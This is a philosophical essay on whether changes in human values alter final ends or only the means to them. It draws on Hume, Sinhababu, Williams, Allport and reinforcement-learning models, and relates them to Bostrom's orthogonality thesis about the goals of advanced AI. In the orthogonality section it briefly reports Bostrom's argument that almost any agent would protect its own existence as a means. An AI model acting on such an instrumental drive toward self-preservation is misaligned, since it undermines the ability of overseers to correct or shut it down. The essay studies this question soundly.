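# Whether human value change alters final ends or only the means to them

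## Final ends, instrumental means and the argument from human change

People change what they care about. They lose or find a faith, leave a career for a family, or stop eating meat after decades of enjoying it. A person who changes in this way may have started or stopped wanting something for its own sake. Or she may ultimately want the same things as before, such as comfort or other people's approval, and have found a different way to get them. The question belongs to the philosophy and psychology of motivation, but it also figures in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some philosophers take human value change as evidence about which goals a very intelligent machine could have.

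### Wanting something for its own sake

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental end is something she wants because she believes it will bring about something else she wants. Häggström (2021) draws the same distinction between final and instrumental goals in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Writers on AI tend to say "goal" or "value" where philosophers say "end", and "terminal" where philosophers say "final". *Terminal vs instrumental*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example that people usually get into cars because they want to be somewhere else, whereas someone who enjoys chocolate can want it without considering what eating it will lead to.

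An instrumental end depends on the belief that it will serve a further end. Yudkowsky observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people do not usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. They no longer want to make the drive, but they still want chocolate. A person can therefore adopt and drop instrumental ends without any change in her final ends, and much of what we ordinarily call changing one's mind is of this kind.

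One thing can be both a final and an instrumental end, as survival is. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that human beings seem to place some final value on staying alive, and that staying alive also helps with nearly any plan that reaches into the future, so even an agent that did not value its own existence would usually have a reason to protect it. Knowledge can also be both. The standard formal models measure the value of information by how much it improves the agent's decisions, which, as Bostrom points out, leaves out anyone who simply wants to know. A commenter in the forum discussion *I reject the notion that one can factorize intelligence from goals* says that much of what people do for fun also furthers their higher goals. For example, a woman might run both because she enjoys it and because it is good for her heart. If her doctor told her that running did nothing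 for her heart, she might run less, but she would not stop. It is therefore often better to ask how much someone would still want a thing if it led to nothing else than to ask whether it is a means or an end.

People can also easily confuse how someone wants a thing with what makes the thing good. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that people conflate the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, explain that a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Several philosophers hold that something can have final value without intrinsic value. A grandmother's ring could be an example. Its owner does not keep it to get something out of it, but its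 value depends on whose ring it was, so an exact copy from a jeweller would not replace it.

The same is true of wanting. A nurse may care about a man's comfort because he is her patient, which is a fact about his relation to her, and still want his comfort for its own sake. The reason someone cares about a thing need not be a further end that the thing serves.

### Nadia

Nadia, an imaginary banker, did well at her bank for years and then retrained as a nurse. She now looks after patients in a hospice for much less money, and she says that her values have changed. At least three explanations fit what she did.

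On the approval reading, Nadia has always wanted other people's approval. When she worked at the bank, she got it from her colleagues and parents. At some point she noticed how people talk about hospice nurses and concluded, perhaps without putting it into words, that nursing would bring her more approval. Her instrumental ends changed because her beliefs did, but her final end stayed the same. This is a fixed-end explanation, which treats an apparent change of values as a change in the means to a deeper, unchanged end. If it is right, Nadia values her patients' comfort only as a means to approval.

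On the specification reading, Nadia always wanted to lead a useful life but had never settled what that would be, and for some years she took banking to be the answer. She has since made this vague end definite, which philosophers call specification. For her, being useful now consists in nursing, rather than being a further end that nursing serves.

On the new-end reading, she now wants her patients to be cared for as an end in itself, which she did not want as a banker. She wished the dying no harm then, but she would have given something up for them only if doing so served some other purpose. Something must have caused the new concern, and her friends' admiration may have been part of the cause, but that would not make admiration its purpose. People come to want things through many influences without wanting them for the sake of those influences.

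The readings differ in what they imply Nadia would do if nobody ever learned what she did at work, or if people began to look down on hospice nurses. If she wanted only approval, she should start looking for other work. If she wants the patients cared for, she has reason to stay, and she should also be glad to hear that a patient did well on a colleague's shift. Her move from the bank to the hospice cannot show which of these is true of her. A mixture is also possible, since one thing can be both a means and an end. She may want the patients comfortable and also enjoy being thought well of for it.

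Nadia's own testimony is some evidence, but perhaps not much. Yudkowsky finds that people who plan perfectly well become confused once they start talking about their goals in the abstract, and "my values have changed" is that kind of talk. Häggström goes further, because he thinks people lack clear insight into their final goals and leaves open whether they have any. If they have none, all three readings are wrong, since each credits Nadia with at least one. These doubts should apply equally to the cynical friend who is certain that Nadia wanted approval all along, since the friend has no clearer view of her motives than she does.

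### Three questions about one change

When Nadia says that her values have changed, a listener might ask whether her final ends changed, whether reasoning changed them, and whether the change was an improvement. People often treat these as one question, but answering one settles less about the others than they might expect.

The approval reading implies that Nadia's final ends did not change, and the new-end reading implies that they did. On the specification reading, the answer depends on whether an end that has become more specific counts as a different end. Bostrom notes that people's beliefs about their final goals can change while the goals stay the same, and he suggests that we often let our values drift because we do not know precisely what they are. Nadia might have cared about the sick since childhood and not discovered this until middle age, in which case only her beliefs about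 her ends changed.

Bostrom thinks that people sometimes change their final goals. His example is somebody who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, but who does not particularly like children at the time of the decision. Bostrom notes that existing ends might lie behind this decision, since the person may place final value on becoming someone who cares about another in this way, or on having the experiences and social role of a parent. These ends may explain the decision, but they do not make the love that follows a means. A father who wanted the experience of fatherhood can come to want his daughter to flourish whether or not he is around to experience it, and he then has a final end that he previously lacked.

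Whether reasoning caused the change is a separate question. Häggström describes people trying out life goals more or less haphazardly until one resonates, and he calls them comparatively easy targets for social and cultural forces. If Nadia's concern for the dying grew over months at her father's bedside, her final ends changed without any argument. On the approval reading, she may have reasoned a good deal about where to find approval and what retraining would cost her, but all of that reasoning was about means. Signs of intelligence in how someone changes their life are therefore poor evidence that intelligence changed their final ends.

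Calling the change an improvement requires a standard, and the obvious candidates are not neutral. Nadia's becoming a nurse was plainly good by the standard of her concern for patients, but that concern is the value whose arrival is in question, and by the standard of a banker's wish for money and standing the change may have been a mistake. If it was an improvement in itself, the standard has to come from somewhere other than Nadia's ends before or after. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, write of people who reflect on their goals on ethical grounds and achieve ethical insight, which implies a yes to all three questions. That may be a fair account of some lives, but it does not fit everyone who thinks hard about ethics. When Cannon put the paper up for criticism in the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one commenter replied that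 we often think our enemies are getting ethics wrong, but that an inability to sustain ethical thinking is a poor explanation of why they do not share our goals. If a clever recruiter argues a man into a violent cause, the man may have acquired a new final end by reasoning and be much the worse for it.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents proposes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that human value change is supposed to bear on. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so a mind at nearly any level of intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". Knowing how intelligent an agent is therefore tells you next to nothing about its final goal, and vice versa. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to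 count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the decimals of pi.

The phrase "in principle" limits the claim to what is possible. Bostrom says explicitly that the thesis does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy in practice. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

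The argument depends mostly on the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it to mean instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't include the ability to tell which final ends are worth having. He shows how narrow it is with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a future Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still forecast and plan impeccably, which is enough to make him intelligent for Bostrom's purposes. By the same definition, Nadia could be just as intelligent at the hospice as she was at the bank.

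The thesis has a precursor in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without the facts alone giving it a new motive. Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports the thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, he argues, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever arriving at those beliefs. He thinks the thesis could hold even if there were objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, because an agent could be superb at means-ends reasoning and lack whatever further faculty such understanding requires.

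Human beings come into the argument because theirs is the only general intelligence anyone has observed at length. Müller and Cannon argue that the thesis fails for an intelligence as broad as ours, citing as evidence that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, argues that an artificial intelligence which, like human beings, forms a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to change its final goal. The forum post *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* draws a similar conclusion from the way thought and new information alter human desires. The usual answer applies the approval reading of Nadia to everyone. One commenter on Cannon's post imagines a person whose parents raised him to make paperclips and who stops once he is free of their control. The commenter suggests that perhaps he only ever wanted to survive,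 or to see his mother's happy face, and the paperclips were a means. Häggström generalises this answer. He argues that if a machine built to maximise paperclips dropped that goal for a worthier one, then paperclips were never its final goal; its goal was to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He concedes that this is a bit circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible.

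## Whether reasoning can change a final end

People who think that humans revise their final ends usually attribute this partly to reflection. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reasoning alone cannot change a final end, and philosophers who disagree with him still tend to start from his argument. His claim was about the role of reasoning when people's wants change, not about whether their wants change.

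### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, distinguishes two kinds of reasoning and argues that neither moves anyone to act by itself. One kind deals with abstract relations, such as those of arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes someone because he wants to pay the debt, and without that desire the total would not motivate him. The other kind concerns cause and effect. When someone expects pain from a thing, she feels an aversion to it, and the aversion spreads to whatever she thinks will cause it. Her reasoning determines where the aversion spreads but does not produce it. If she cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they were connected would not move her.

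Hume argues that reason alone cannot restrain a desire, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. This is why he calls reason the "slave of the passions", where "passions" covers desires as well as emotions. When we say that a man's reason overcame his anger, Hume thinks another desire did, perhaps one so calm that the man mistook it for reasoning. Kindness to children and the love of life are often calm in this way. So a woman who remembers reasoning her way to a concern for strangers may be remembering a calm desire she already had. Hume could be right about her, but this would be hard to show, because on his own account we know calm desires more by their effects than by how they feel.

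Hume also argues that a passion cannot contradict reason because it does not represent anything. He thinks being angry has no more to do with truth than being thirsty or being over five feet tall. This seems wrong about anger, because people are usually angry at someone about something, but it may still be right about desire. A farmer who believes it is raining is mistaken if the sky is clear, but a farmer who wants rain is not. Hume allows that we call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief about what exists or what will work. He might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stop as soon as someone convinced him that it was not. But the mistake was in his judgment, and he likes delicious things as much as before.

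In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he has no reason to give. He could also say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that he wants money for the pleasure it gets him, but he would have no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume thinks the reasons have to stop somewhere, because a person cannot want each thing only for the sake of another without end.

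This is a good argument that people have final ends, but it does not show that those ends stay the same. The man might give one last answer at twenty and a different one at fifty. The last answer also does not have to be pleasure or pain, since Hume says in the same appendix that virtue is desirable on its own account. The claim that reasoning cannot change final ends has to rest on the argument in the *Treatise*.

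### Desires from desires

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) turns Hume's view into a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", which holds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if she reasons from at least one desire. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) specifies that reasoning creates a new desire for something if and only if it combines a desire for an end with a belief that the thing would make that end more likely. Reasoning removes a desire, on this account, only by breaking up such a pair of desire and belief.

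On the approval reading of Nadia's move to the hospice, her wish to be a nurse came from such a pair. On the new-end reading, she wants her patients cared for as an end in itself. The 2018 principle implies that this desire was not the conclusion of any reasoning, since reasoning produces only desires for things that make something else more likely. She could still have acquired it in another way, such as through grief or long habit. Sinhababu offers the principle as an empirical claim about human beings and allows that there could be other kinds of agent that do not fit it.

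Stephen Darwall, a critic of the Humean view, thinks that some human beings do not fit it either. In his example, retold in a review of Sinhababu's book *Humean Nature*, a student called Roberta sees a film about poor workers whom companies brutally exploit. She is shocked and soon helps to organise a boycott, which nobody would have expected of her before. Darwall holds that her new beliefs about the workers gave her the desire to help. Sinhababu replies that her dismay is evidence of an older desire. In his theory, a desire moves people to act, makes them glad or sorry at news that bears on it, and draws their attention to whatever they associate with it. Beliefs alone do none of this, so if the film upset Roberta, she must already have wanted people not to suffer, even if she had never thought of doing anything about it.

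That is plausible about most students who see such a film, but Roberta's dismay does not prove it, because we would also expect dismay if she began to care about the workers while watching. We would need to know how she had reacted to such news before, for instance whether she had ever felt a pang at a newspaper report and turned the page.

### The regress problem

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a dilemma for the idea that someone can reason from one final end to another. Suppose that someone gives up one final end for another because she judges the new one better. If her old end fell short of some standard that she cares about, then that standard looks like her real final end, and the old end was only a means of meeting it. If it fell short of no such standard, she had no reason to change.

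In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Petersen (2020) asks whether a machine could learn human values, and restates the problem for anything that learns. Learning requires some measure of error. If cosmic rays rearranged a man's brain and improved his thinking by chance, we would not say he had learned anything. The chess program AlphaZero does learn, and after a few hours of play against itself it came to rate its queen above its knights. It would still give up the queen to win the game, because winning was the standard by which it had learned the queen's value. Häggström argues similarly that an agent judges any proposed goal by the goal it already has.

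A person could judge a final end without appealing to a deeper end that she already has, although the dilemma assumes that she cannot. She could judge it by several other final ends that are no deeper than it is, or by a standard that she follows without wanting anything from it. For example, people drop a belief when they notice that it contradicts another, and they do not usually do this in order to achieve consistency.

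### Making a vague end definite

Bernard Williams accepted Hume's basic point but thought deliberation includes much more than a search for means. In *Internal and external reasons* he argues that what a person has reason to do depends on her "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. Deliberation can add to this set or remove things from it. She may work out how to fit two aims into one week, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her without measuring them on a common scale. If she wants an entertaining evening, she may also work out what would make for one. She might settle on dinner with friends, which would be the entertainment itself rather than a means to it.

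Specification is a way of reasoning about final ends that Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson have defended. People start from a vague final end and what they know about themselves and the world, and arrive at a more definite end that they still want for its own sake. Petersen's example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. We could say that Scrooge used to want to hoard wealth and learned to want to spread good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and changed his mind about how. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two descriptions, because a wish for happiness determines so little by itself, as Aristotle complained.

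Whether a final end has changed seems to depend on how much of its content was settled beforehand. Bostrom imagines a machine whose final goal is to realise whatever values he has described in an envelope. As the machine learns more about him, its guesses about the contents improve, but its final goal stays the same. Nadia's wish to lead a useful life may likewise have had a definite content that she had yet to discover, or it may have had no definite content at all.

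Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values really do change, proposes to count a development as genuine value change only if it could have gone another way. In one of the essay's examples, Clara once thought that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think that it also ruled out deceiving people by saying true ones. She could instead have come to care about whether people are honest gladly or only from duty. The test cannot be enough by itself, since a change of means could also have gone another way, as when Nadia might have looked for approval as a firefighter. But it does show what is unusual about Clara's case, which is that two people who began with her vague idea of honesty could end up admiring different conduct for its own sake, without either being mistaken about what the original idea required.

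Sinhababu can deal with much of this, because he counts constitutive means as means. The desire for dinner with friends comes from a desire for an entertaining evening and a belief that the dinner would be one. This account works less well for Nadia than for the dinner if her end was truly open, because then no fact about usefulness could make her belief correct, and she was deciding what to want. But she still reasoned from a desire she already had, which is all the 2009 principle requires. Specification can therefore take someone from a vague final end to a definite one that others with the same starting point would reject, but not to an end unconnected with anything she wanted before.

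### Imagination

Williams also counts imagination as part of deliberation. A person may lose his desire for something once he has a more concrete sense of what it would involve. Someone who has long wanted to live alone on an island, for example, might imagine a wet February there and no longer want to go. Imagination can also create new desires.

Sinhababu thinks that vivid images strengthen desires people already have. The islander disliked being cold and lonely all along, and picturing February made the dislike strong enough to outweigh competing desires. Sinhababu takes from Hume the story of Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks. Aristides told the Athenians only that the plan was advantageous and unjust, and they voted against it. "Advantage" is hard to picture, so if they had been able to imagine destroying enemy ships and raiding the coasts, they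 might have voted the other way without any new desire. This account is convincing when imagination changes which existing desire is strongest. It is less helpful for explaining why someone who imagines a way of life unlike anything she has known starts to want it, unless we assume she already had a more general desire that covers it.

For Williams, deliberation can take people a long way from their original motives, but it has to start from something they already care about. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams allows that Owen might come to believe that family honour is a reason to enlist, and that he would then have a motive to do so. But Williams does not see how Owen could reach that belief by deliberating correctly, because nothing Owen now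 cares about leads to it.

### Adjusting ends to fit one another

Petersen answers the dilemma with coherence, and compares it to planning the tables at a wedding. We score how well each pair of guests gets on, then move people around to raise the total. No guest has a fixed place, and the plan does not exist for the sake of any one of them. A person's ends and beliefs might settle in the same way. Suppose a woman wants to be honest and also wants everyone around her to be content, each for its own sake. She keeps finding that she cannot have both, and over some years of thinking about it she stops minding when people are displeased. One of her two final ends is now much weaker or gone. If it is gone, a final end has changed because it fitted badly with her other ends, not because it failed as a means to something else.

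A Humean can reply that she still wishes to please people but cares more about honesty, in which case we would expect her to feel some regret. If she feels none, the Humean can say that she also wanted to be at one with herself and gave up an end to achieve it. Petersen comes close to agreeing. In 2016 he wrote that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal, though substantive enough to influence reasoning. In 2020 he conceded that we could call maximal coherence the fixed, final goal of an agent who reasons like this, but added that nobody could pursue coherence alone, because there have to be other ends to make coherent.

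The concession weakens his position less than it might seem to. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's remark that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. A coherent Caligula and a coherent saint would both aim at coherence, but that shared aim would explain almost nothing about what either of them does.

A more serious worry is that people can reach coherence too easily. Petersen observes that when we want grapes that seem out of reach, we sometimes look for another way to get them and sometimes stop wanting them. Both remove the conflict. He uses the term "thinkful wishing" for adjusting our wants to suit the facts, as wishful thinkers adjust their beliefs to suit their wants. A prisoner who loses his desire for freedom has made his ends fit his circumstances, but few of us would say that he had reasoned well about what to want.

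It can also be hard to tell whether incoherence has changed someone's end or only her plan. Petersen borrows from Sharon Street the case of Hortense, who, like Parfit's character, does not mind the prospect of pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to arrange to be forced, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. She might decide that paying for the anaesthetic is less trouble. She would then behave like everyone else while remaining as indifferent to future Tuesdays as before.

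Michael Smith, whom many philosophers regard as a leading defender of the Humean view, gives reasoning a more direct role. He explains rationality partly by how well a person's desires fit together, and he thinks that believing it would be rational to want something can cause a person to want it, possibly for its own sake. Sinhababu objects that this would make the passions the slaves of reason, and he accuses Smith of betraying Hume to the Kantians.

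Smith might be right even if Hume would have rejected his view. Sinhababu's stronger argument is that desire already explains what other philosophers attribute to beliefs about duty. A lecturer who has promised to return some papers stays in to mark them while his friends go to a party, and says that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu explains this by an aversion to breaking promises, since the lecturer feels anxious at the thought of facing his students without the marked papers. Both sides already need aversions to explain why people move away from bees, so the Humean theory is simpler. This account of the lecturer seems right, but the dispute with Smith is about where such an aversion comes from, and how it feels is only indirect evidence about that. The gain in simplicity is also modest, because a rival theory has to include just one more way for desires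 to arise.

### Ends that consist in acquiring ends

Some ends can be met only by acquiring other ends. The philosopher David Schmidtz calls them maieutic ends, after the Greek word for midwifery. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She concludes that medical school would lead to one, trains as a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery as an end in itself, whatever other reasons she has for it. She began with a wish for a settled aim and some beliefs about medicine, and she now has a final end that she previously lacked.

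This partly answers the regress problem. Kate chose surgery by a further standard, namely whether it would give her a settled aim. But when she operates, she is trying to save the patient, much as Bostrom's parent comes to love the child for its own sake, whatever the reasons for having it. Petersen's dilemma leaves out the possibility that someone picks an end by one standard and later pursues it for its own sake.

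Sinhababu could accept nearly all of this. Kate reasoned from a desire for a career, as his principle requires, and arrived at a desire for a means to it, going to medical school. Her love of surgery came later and need not be the conclusion of an argument, since a means can become an end through practice, without any reasoning. Her story shows that a person can gain new final ends as a result of thinking, but it does not show that a person can infer a final end.

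### Aspiration and transformative experience

Agnes Callard's account of aspiration concerns people who try to acquire a value they cannot yet properly appreciate. In summarising it, Ammann mentions someone who wants to enjoy haute cuisine before he is able to. Such a person acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something good. He orders the unfamiliar dish, pays attention and tries again, and if all goes well he comes to value the food as its admirers do. Callard regards this process as rational because he has guided himself to the new value.

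The experiences that L. A. Paul calls transformative change people in ways they could hardly have imagined beforehand. Ammann's examples include becoming a parent, living in a completely unfamiliar culture and nearly dying. A woman may come out of such an experience with new final ends. But if she could not foresee what having them would be like, she cannot have chosen the experience by weighing them, and people who nearly die have usually not chosen the experience at all. These cases are therefore decent evidence that final ends change, but poor evidence that reasoning changes them. Callard needs her aspirant to have a grasp of the value that falls short of full appreciation but is strong enough to guide her.

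Ammann argues more generally that new values are unavoidable. People have limited minds and keep meeting things they have never considered, so they must sometimes form values about them from scratch. It doesn't follow that their final ends change, because people can judge new things by the ends they already have. For example, someone who sees an umbrella for the first time can want it because they already want to stay dry.

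Petersen's dilemma also applies to someone who tries to acquire a new value. Ammann describes a man called Garry who sets out to value poetry and succeeds. If Garry already wanted, even faintly, what poetry has to offer, then practice strengthened an old desire. If he did not want it at all, something else must have kept him reading. Ammann raises the possibility that it was pleasure, in which case Garry only found a better way to get something he had always wanted. This explanation is not very convincing for a beginner who struggles with difficult poems, since he could have found pleasure more easily elsewhere. It also leaves out how he corrects himself. He goes back to a poem that bored him because he suspects he missed something in it, and that suspicion is hard to explain without mentioning the value he has only half grasped.

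A Humean can still explain it. Garry wants to know what is good about the poem, if anything is, and he believes that a friend who loves it sees more in it than he does. Given that desire and belief, each rereading is an ordinary means to an end. His love of poetry would then be an effect of the rereading, as Kate's love of surgery was an effect of her training. At each step Garry reasons from something he already wants, and Sinhababu's principle could be true of every one. But by the time he reads a poem for its own sake, his own thinking has guided him to an end that he could not have inferred from the ones he started with.

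## How something wanted as a means comes to be wanted for itself

Kate came to love surgery, and Garry came to love poetry, without inferring the new end from an old one. Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to explain how an end can develop from something a person does for another reason.

### Money and virtue

John Stuart Mill says in *Utilitarianism* that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it only for what it will buy. But they come to associate it with the things it gets them, and some end up wanting to have it more than they want to spend it. A miser's love of money can keep growing while he loses interest in what he could buy. Mill thinks people can come to love power, fame and virtue in the same way. They first value virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and some later love it for itself.

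The miser is a good example because his other wants have faded. If he still longed for a bigger house, we could say he was saving up for one. It is also hard to explain his saving by an older desire to feel safe. Savings do make people feel safe, but if that were why he wanted them, we would expect him to relax once he had enough, and misers rarely do.

The miser is an awkward example for Mill, who holds that people desire only happiness as an end, and that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain. He therefore says that the miser wants money as a part of his happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore finds what Mill admits about money in "naked and glaring contradiction" with psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure. Moore seems to be right, since money is not a kind of pleasure. But Mill could have given up psychological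 hedonism and kept his account of the miser.

### Motives that outlast the need they served

Many psychologists of the early twentieth century traced every adult motive to a few inborn instincts. William McDougall thought that a collector of bric-a-brac and a philanthropist were both driven by the parental instinct. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. He described the bond between the new motive and the old need as "historical, not functional", and called the new motive's independence functional autonomy.

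One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker, and he longs for the sea more than ever. He may have come to want for itself what he first wanted as a means. But perhaps he always liked the company on board or being far from home, and the need to earn a living only took him to where he could have these things. In that case, his longing did not grow out of his need for money.

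Allport's example of a reluctant mother is harder to explain in this way. She does not want her baby but looks after him because she fears the neighbours' criticism and the law, and perhaps because she hopes he will support her in old age. Years later her son is a criminal who drains her savings. The neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer requires her to do anything for him, but she stands by him. None of her first motives could explain this. Allport thinks her love came from the practice of caring for the child. It may instead have come from an inborn tendency to become attached to a baby one feeds and holds, in which case her fear of the neighbours only kept her close to him long enough for the attachment to form. Either way, she has come to want her son to be all right for his own sake.

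Allport also cites experiments on rats. In one, researchers put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on the animals' ears twice, four days apart, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. In another experiment, rats that had learned a habit when hungry often went on performing it when they were full. These results show that behaviour can outlast its purpose, but not that the rats wanted to behave that way. People flick light switches out of habit during a power cut, and nobody thinks they want to do it for its own sake. The mother's case is better evidence of a new desire, because she gives things up for her son.

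McDougall objected that if a means can turn into a motive through use, the skills we practise most should motivate us most. But adults have practised walking and getting dressed for decades, and they mostly do both in order to get on with something else. Allport answered that only unfinished skills motivate people. A child who is learning to walk does it for its own sake, and a new driver is keen to drive, but both lose interest once the skill is automatic. A scientist's problems are never all solved and an artist's technique is never perfect, so their interests can last a lifetime.

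This is a good answer about skills, and it explains why Kate could go on loving surgery after twenty years. It does not cover all of Allport's examples. One is a city-dweller who yearns for the hills where he grew up, and this man is not trying to master anything about them.

### When a means and its goal fuse

Allport's human examples cover years or decades, but psychologists have since looked for the beginnings of the process in experiments that take less than an hour. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose that an activity becomes its own end, to some degree, when a person stops separating it from the goal it serves. They call this means-ends fusion. They expect more of it when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when they are uniquely connected, when they seem similar, and when the goal follows quickly.

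Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach tested how the timing of a reward affects motivation in *It's about time* (2018). In one experiment, people read a book excerpt for pay, with some expecting a bonus immediately and others in a month. *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, a later review by Fishbach and Woolley, reports that the first group enjoyed the excerpt more and were more likely to keep reading in their free time. According to Cornell University, where Woolley works, an earlier reward led to a 35 per cent increase in the number of people who kept reading after the reward ended, compared with 19 per cent for a larger reward.

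Once the money stopped, people who were reading only for it had no reason to go on, whether their bonus was due early or late. So the early bonus probably made the reading itself more attractive, but we do not know how long this lasted. Someone who reads on for a few minutes because she is in a good mood has not acquired a final end, as Allport's mother has.

Fishbach and Woolley also use "intrinsic" more broadly than philosophers use "final". They describe an employee so absorbed in pursuing a bonus that he probably experiences his work as an end in itself. But if he would lose interest as soon as his employer cancelled the bonus, the work is a means, however much he enjoys it. People can be absorbed in something they want for what it brings, and they can also want a thing for its own sake without enjoying it, as the mother of a criminal son might.

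A reward can also make people want something less. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973), whose experiment Fishbach and Woolley describe, offered a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a ribbon to children who already liked drawing. Once the children no longer expected an award, they drew much less than before. Fishbach and Woolley think that the award weakened the association between drawing and the children's original goal of expressing themselves. Yet Allport cites industrial research in which workers sped up for a special incentive and kept up the faster pace after the incentive ended. Fishbach and Woolley would probably attribute the difference to what people expect. Workers expect to get paid, so a bonus does not make them wonder why they are working, but a prize for drawing might suggest to a child that people draw for prizes.

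People make many New Year's resolutions only for the results, such as getting fit. Woolley and Fishbach asked people in January how enjoyable and how important their resolutions were, and asked two months later whether they had kept them. Enjoyment predicted whether people kept their resolutions, but importance did not. This suggests that people often give up a means that never becomes attractive in itself, even if they still think the goal matters. It does not show that the enjoyment developed with practice, since some people may have enjoyed running from the first day.

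### A fixed reward and changing values

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, have a more exact account of how new likings form. They distinguish a reward function from a value function. The reward function is the signal that trains the agent. In a person, it might make sweet things good and pain bad from birth. The value function is the agent's estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to, and it changes as the agent learns from experience.

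Suppose that a girl hears an ice-cream van on three summer days and eats an ice cream each time. Eating it gives her a reward of 1, and the van's tune gives her no reward. In a standard model, she compares her estimate for each situation with what she gets next, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. If the fraction is a half, then:

new value = old value + ½ × (reward + value of the next situation − old value)

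Both values start at 0. On the first day the tune leads to eating, which she does not value yet, so the value of the tune stays at 0. Eating gives her a reward of 1, so the value of eating rises to 0.5. On the second day the tune leads to eating, which now has a value of 0.5, so the value of the tune rises to 0.25. The value of eating then rises to 0.75. On the third day the value of the tune reaches 0.5. She now brightens when she hears the van, although the tune has never given her any reward and her reward function has not changed.

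The value she has stored for the tune doesn't record why it is high. If her father tells her that the van has run out of ice cream, she may work out that the tune won't lead to any and lose interest. But if she relies on the stored value, she will brighten at the tune anyway. Psychologists can separate these two ways of choosing by making a reward worthless after training, which they call outcome devaluation. A stored value is a plausible mechanism for what Mill calls association, through which his miser comes to find money attractive without thinking of anything he could buy.

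However, the same model predicts that such likings fade. If the van keeps coming without any ice cream, the value of its tune falls to 0.25 the first time, then to 0.125, and soon to almost nothing. This seems to contradict Allport, who described motives that last for decades without the reward that first produced them.

The model can explain why the banker still longs for the sea. An agent corrects its estimate of a situation only when it meets that situation again, and he has not been to sea for years, so nothing has corrected the high value he learned there. If this explanation is right, his longing should fade after a few disappointing voyages. The mother's case is different because she deals with her son all the time and he keeps disappointing her. If the model applies to her, something about standing by him must still be rewarding.

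### Imagined approval

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human motivation, describes a reward that could lead people to want a means for itself. He calls it Approval Reward. People feel pleasure when friends or people they admire seem to feel good about them, and displeasure when those people seem to feel bad about them. Byrnes thinks that imagining such a reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward. He would not be surprised if some people thought about how they come across to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. If a man's friends like baggy jeans, he can feel a little proud of wearing them even when he is alone.

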